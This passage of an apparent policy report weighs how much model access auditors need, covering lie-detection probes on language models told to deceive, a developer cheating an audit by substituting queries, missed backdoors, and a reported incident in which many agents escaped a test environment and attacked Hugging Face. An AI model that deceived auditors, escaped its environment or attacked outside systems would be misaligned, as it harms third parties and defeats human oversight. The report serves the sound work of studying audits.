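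The second audit tested whether a probe could detect a cheating developer. When the auditor sent a query, the developer reported the model's response to a different query, chosen to reverse the prediction while still looking plausible. A probe given only the prediction did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. Adding the logit raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing.

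An auditor with the weights wouldn't need a probe to detect a substituted query. They could run the original query themselves and compare the answers, as long as they had the right weights. The experiment stops just short of this level of access, which would have settled the question. It also assumes that the developer reports real activations for the substituted query. Goyal and colleagues point out that inventing consistent activations for several layers would be harder than changing a prediction, but a determined developer might try.

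For the third audit, the probes tried to detect lies told by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether factual statements were true, sometimes with instructions to deceive the user. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table gives average AUROCs. (The 0.73 is the 0.90 beside it minus the reported gain of 0.17 from extra transcripts.)

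| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so most of the benefit came from the first one. But the levels were cumulative and always started with the layer nearest the output, so a middle layer might have done just as well on its own. That would be useful because a developer can expose a middle layer more safely.

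The probes without access to the hidden layers were at a serious disadvantage because they received the text as compressed token counts, without the word order, and had no facts to check it against. The lies were wrong answers to true-or-false questions, so a human auditor with an encyclopedia could have caught most of them from the text alone. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better with the same resources. The gap between the rows is therefore weak evidence about auditors who can check the facts, though it may be a better guide for lies that nobody outside the model can check.

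The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that weren't in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, where the model gave a different answer under pressure than under neutral conditions, probes with 3,000 transcripts scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, which is no better than chance. Access to hidden layers gave slightly lower scores there than log-probabilities alone. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the extra information let the probes learn details specific to the lies they were trained on. An auditor usually won't know what kind of lie to expect, so I'd give these results more weight than the 0.99.

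None of these experiments gave access to anything deeper than activations, so they can't show what a method that reads or changes weights would add. Goyal and colleagues name weights and training data as the next levels to test.

### The argument over black-box audits

The best-known argument for deeper access is Casper, Kolt and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). A model has too many possible inputs to test, so black-box auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss a backdoor. They also can't study a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

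Casper and colleagues define white-box access as full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. They also describe an alternative, "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any process on the model indirectly but not copy its parameters. In their table of audit techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the parameters.

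That makes their position easier for developers to accept than the title suggests, but developers still have to restrict what leaves the machine, as they do with submitted code. The table lists weights and activations together as the requirement for interpretability, so it doesn't show which methods could work with activations alone.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask what access every auditor should have. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without its weights, and the trained model. The same data and procedure can produce many different models, so only access to the trained model lets an auditor test how a particular model behaves.

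One paper concludes that auditors need at least black-box access to the trained model, meaning they can query it but not see its internals. This access reveals little about how the model works, and auditors can use the same test on models with different architectures. The paper compares it to crash-testing a car, while having the weights would be like also being able to inspect every component. Stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system, which could hurt the company's competitive position or help someone exploit the model's weaknesses.

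Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always enough, for instance when an auditor needs to know what the developers intended. They suggest deciding how much more access to provide by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor first decides what to presume and how much error to tolerate, then works out what evidence could overturn the presumption.

Their argument that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice looks weaker now. In Goyal and colleagues' second audit, which Cen co-designed, the developer broke that guarantee by answering a different query from the one the auditor sent, and the auditor could not detect this from predictions alone.

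The two papers disagree less than their titles imply. Both accept that some audits need more than black-box access, and neither requires the developer to give away the weights. They differ mainly in their starting point. Cen and Alur say an auditor who wants more than queries should show what evidence requires it, while Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit is meant to be especially rigorous.

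Bucknall and Trager propose giving researchers the minimum access each study needs. Interpretability research needs a lot, including the ability to observe and modify both weights and activations, yet the core features they recommend for a research API include neither. Their 2023 interviews may help explain this, because the 12 researchers agreed that mature interpretability methods would be especially valuable for evaluating models but disagreed about whether the field could develop them.

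The access an auditor needs also depends on what they want to prove. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) consider text-only access enough to show that a system can do something. One harmful answer proves that harmful answers are possible. But text-only access can't support a claim about the model's internal mechanism, and even open weights are only sometimes enough. Questions about how training data shaped a model may also require the data, checkpoints or gradients.

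Michaelov and colleagues also warn that a closed model can change while keeping its name. An earlier study compared two releases each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three months apart in 2023, and found that accuracy at recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60%. An audit report can therefore go out of date without anyone outside the company noticing. To avoid this, auditors need a stable, labelled version of the model, which a developer can provide without exposing any weights.

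### How much research depends on weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight families of open models. They found 258 that used the models in ways that required access to the weights, or 242 after removing duplicates.

| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Does it need weights? |
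|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Mostly |
| Examining internals | 27% | Mostly |
| Compressing the model | 27% | Yes |
| Other modifications | 16% | Yes |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | Yes |
| Combining models | 8% | Yes |
| Testing hardware | 1% | Yes |

Many papers appear in more than one row. The eighth use, prompting, doesn't need weights, and it accounted for almost all the uses in a second sample of 137 papers on closed models. That sample includes eight papers that involved fine-tuning versions of GPT-3. Miller and colleagues had to search for these papers separately.

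The figure of nearly half shows that uses requiring weights are common, but it doesn't measure their share of all AI research. The sample favoured highly cited papers that named an open model in the title or abstract, and many of the papers left out only mentioned a model without using it.

Miller and colleagues counted work as requiring weights if researchers could not have done it through a closed model's existing services, using OpenAI's fine-tuning API as the benchmark. They note that developers could in theory offer much more. Among their examples of work that examines internals, one study visualised and altered a model's attention, which an activation interface could support. Another tracked how the parameters changed during training to find out which data influenced the model, which requires the weights or a developer willing to do the calculation. Fine-tuning, the most common use,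 often needs only a sufficiently flexible training interface.

The CSET count is good evidence that closed services are too limited for a lot of research, but much weaker evidence that researchers need the files.

### What the rules require

Developers who sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues explain that this can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, but that the Code doesn't define what each involves. They propose three levels of access to fill the gap, each including everything in the level before.

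| Level | Standard in the Code | Access to the model that it adds |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | Querying the model, its checkpoints and versions without safety training; reading its reasoning |
| AL2 | State of the art | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, choice of sampling method, responses of safety filters |
| AL3 | More innovative | Activations, gradients, logits, fine-tuning with any loss function, full access to safety filters |

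None of the access levels includes reading the weights. An evaluator with AL3 access could train probes or look for a "toxic persona" feature, but couldn't subtract one checkpoint from another unless the interface leaked the weights. Otherwise, the developer would have to do the subtraction.

The lowest level of access includes checkpoints as models to query, but this rests on an interpretation of the Code. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code requires developers to let evaluators use the versions with the fewest safety mitigations for monitoring after release. They infer that signatories probably have to provide checkpoints for full risk assessments too. That inference seems weak, because a developer could comply by supplying one version without safety training and no record of how the model developed.

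The Code is more specific about what else evaluators should get. Where appropriate for the risk and the method, this includes the training data, the system prompt and earlier test results. Evaluators should also have at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A voluntary standard called AEF-1 asks for "sufficient technical access" to assess the subject of the evaluation, again without giving details.

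Annex VII of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the body assessing certain high-risk systems request access to the trained model, "including its relevant parameters". It can do so only when access is necessary and other reasonable means have proved insufficient. The provision covers only official assessors in this procedure, so it does not give independent researchers access.

Other laws focus on outcomes and paperwork. New York City's law on hiring software requires an annual bias audit that compares how often the software selects people from different groups. This comparison is close to the task where Goyal and colleagues found that access to internals hardly helped. Cen and Alur summarize seven laws and proposals, including the EU's data protection rules and Canada's directive on automated decisions, and mention no right for auditors to inspect weights or checkpoints. California's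 privacy law even states that its section on risk assessments doesn't require businesses to reveal trade secrets.

### What evaluators have been given

External evaluators have mostly received less access than the levels above describe. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which external evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model. They relied on public information, so private arrangements may have gone further. Developers had sometimes provided more than query access. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of how the filters worked.

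The UK institute and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, also had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Evaluators have to trust some of what developers tell them. In one evaluation, OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own results.

METR's best-known investigation came after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. California's law on frontier models didn't require OpenAI to report the breach, because the law covers only narrowly defined critical incidents.

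METR's report of August 2026 still established that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Investigators learn this from records of what agents wrote and did, and the weights wouldn't have shown it. Weights or earlier checkpoints might have helped show whether a particular stage of training had made the agents more willing to attack. Even for that question, the ability to run the model would probably have been the first thing to request.

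In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation. By October, Reuters was reporting a fight over how much of such evaluations would become public.

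Embedded evaluators could in principle use every method in this report, since they would work where the weights are. But METR's researchers were also in the building, and they couldn't even send the main model a prompt. The pledges will matter for interpretability only if the terms let evaluators run their own analyses on the weights, or have the developer run them, and publish what they find. Goyal and colleagues also see a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators, who may get deep access, and a larger group of outside auditors, who would be more independent but see less.

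### What developers stand to lose

Developers' most serious worry is theft of the weights. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and list precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, supervised document rooms and confidentiality agreements. These are reasonable, but a confidentiality agreement can't undo a leak, and someone with a stolen weight file can immediately run the model and remove its safety training. That risk is a good reason to keep the file on the developer's machines, but a much weaker one for refusing to run an auditor's analysis there and return a few hundred numbers.

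Weights may not be a developer's most sensitive trade secret. Cen and Alur think the training procedure is arguably a company's most valuable intellectual property. Charnock and colleagues' top access level gives evaluators details of how the developer selects and processes its training data, but not the weights. A developer that agreed to that access but refused a supervised analysis of the weights would need a reason other than trade secrets.

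Evaluators who work for several companies could carry ideas from one to another, even without meaning to. The risk is greater with embedded evaluators than with outsiders who receive a list of tokens from a fixed menu.

Privacy concerns apply mainly to training data and user records. Weights raise some concern too, since researchers have extracted training text from deployed models through ordinary APIs, and someone with the weights could try the same without filters or rate limits. But an auditor who receives only loss values or composition scores learns almost nothing about any individual.

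Whichever kind of access a developer provides, its staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and check what information leaves the company. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may not have people with the right experience. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and following common standards, so that developers and auditors don't have to negotiate everything from scratch.

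Short deadlines reduce this burden on the developer but limit which methods an auditor can use. In less than a week, an auditor with the weights could examine some attention heads and compare two checkpoints, but would struggle to tune a parameter decomposition for an unfamiliar model, even with access to all the files.
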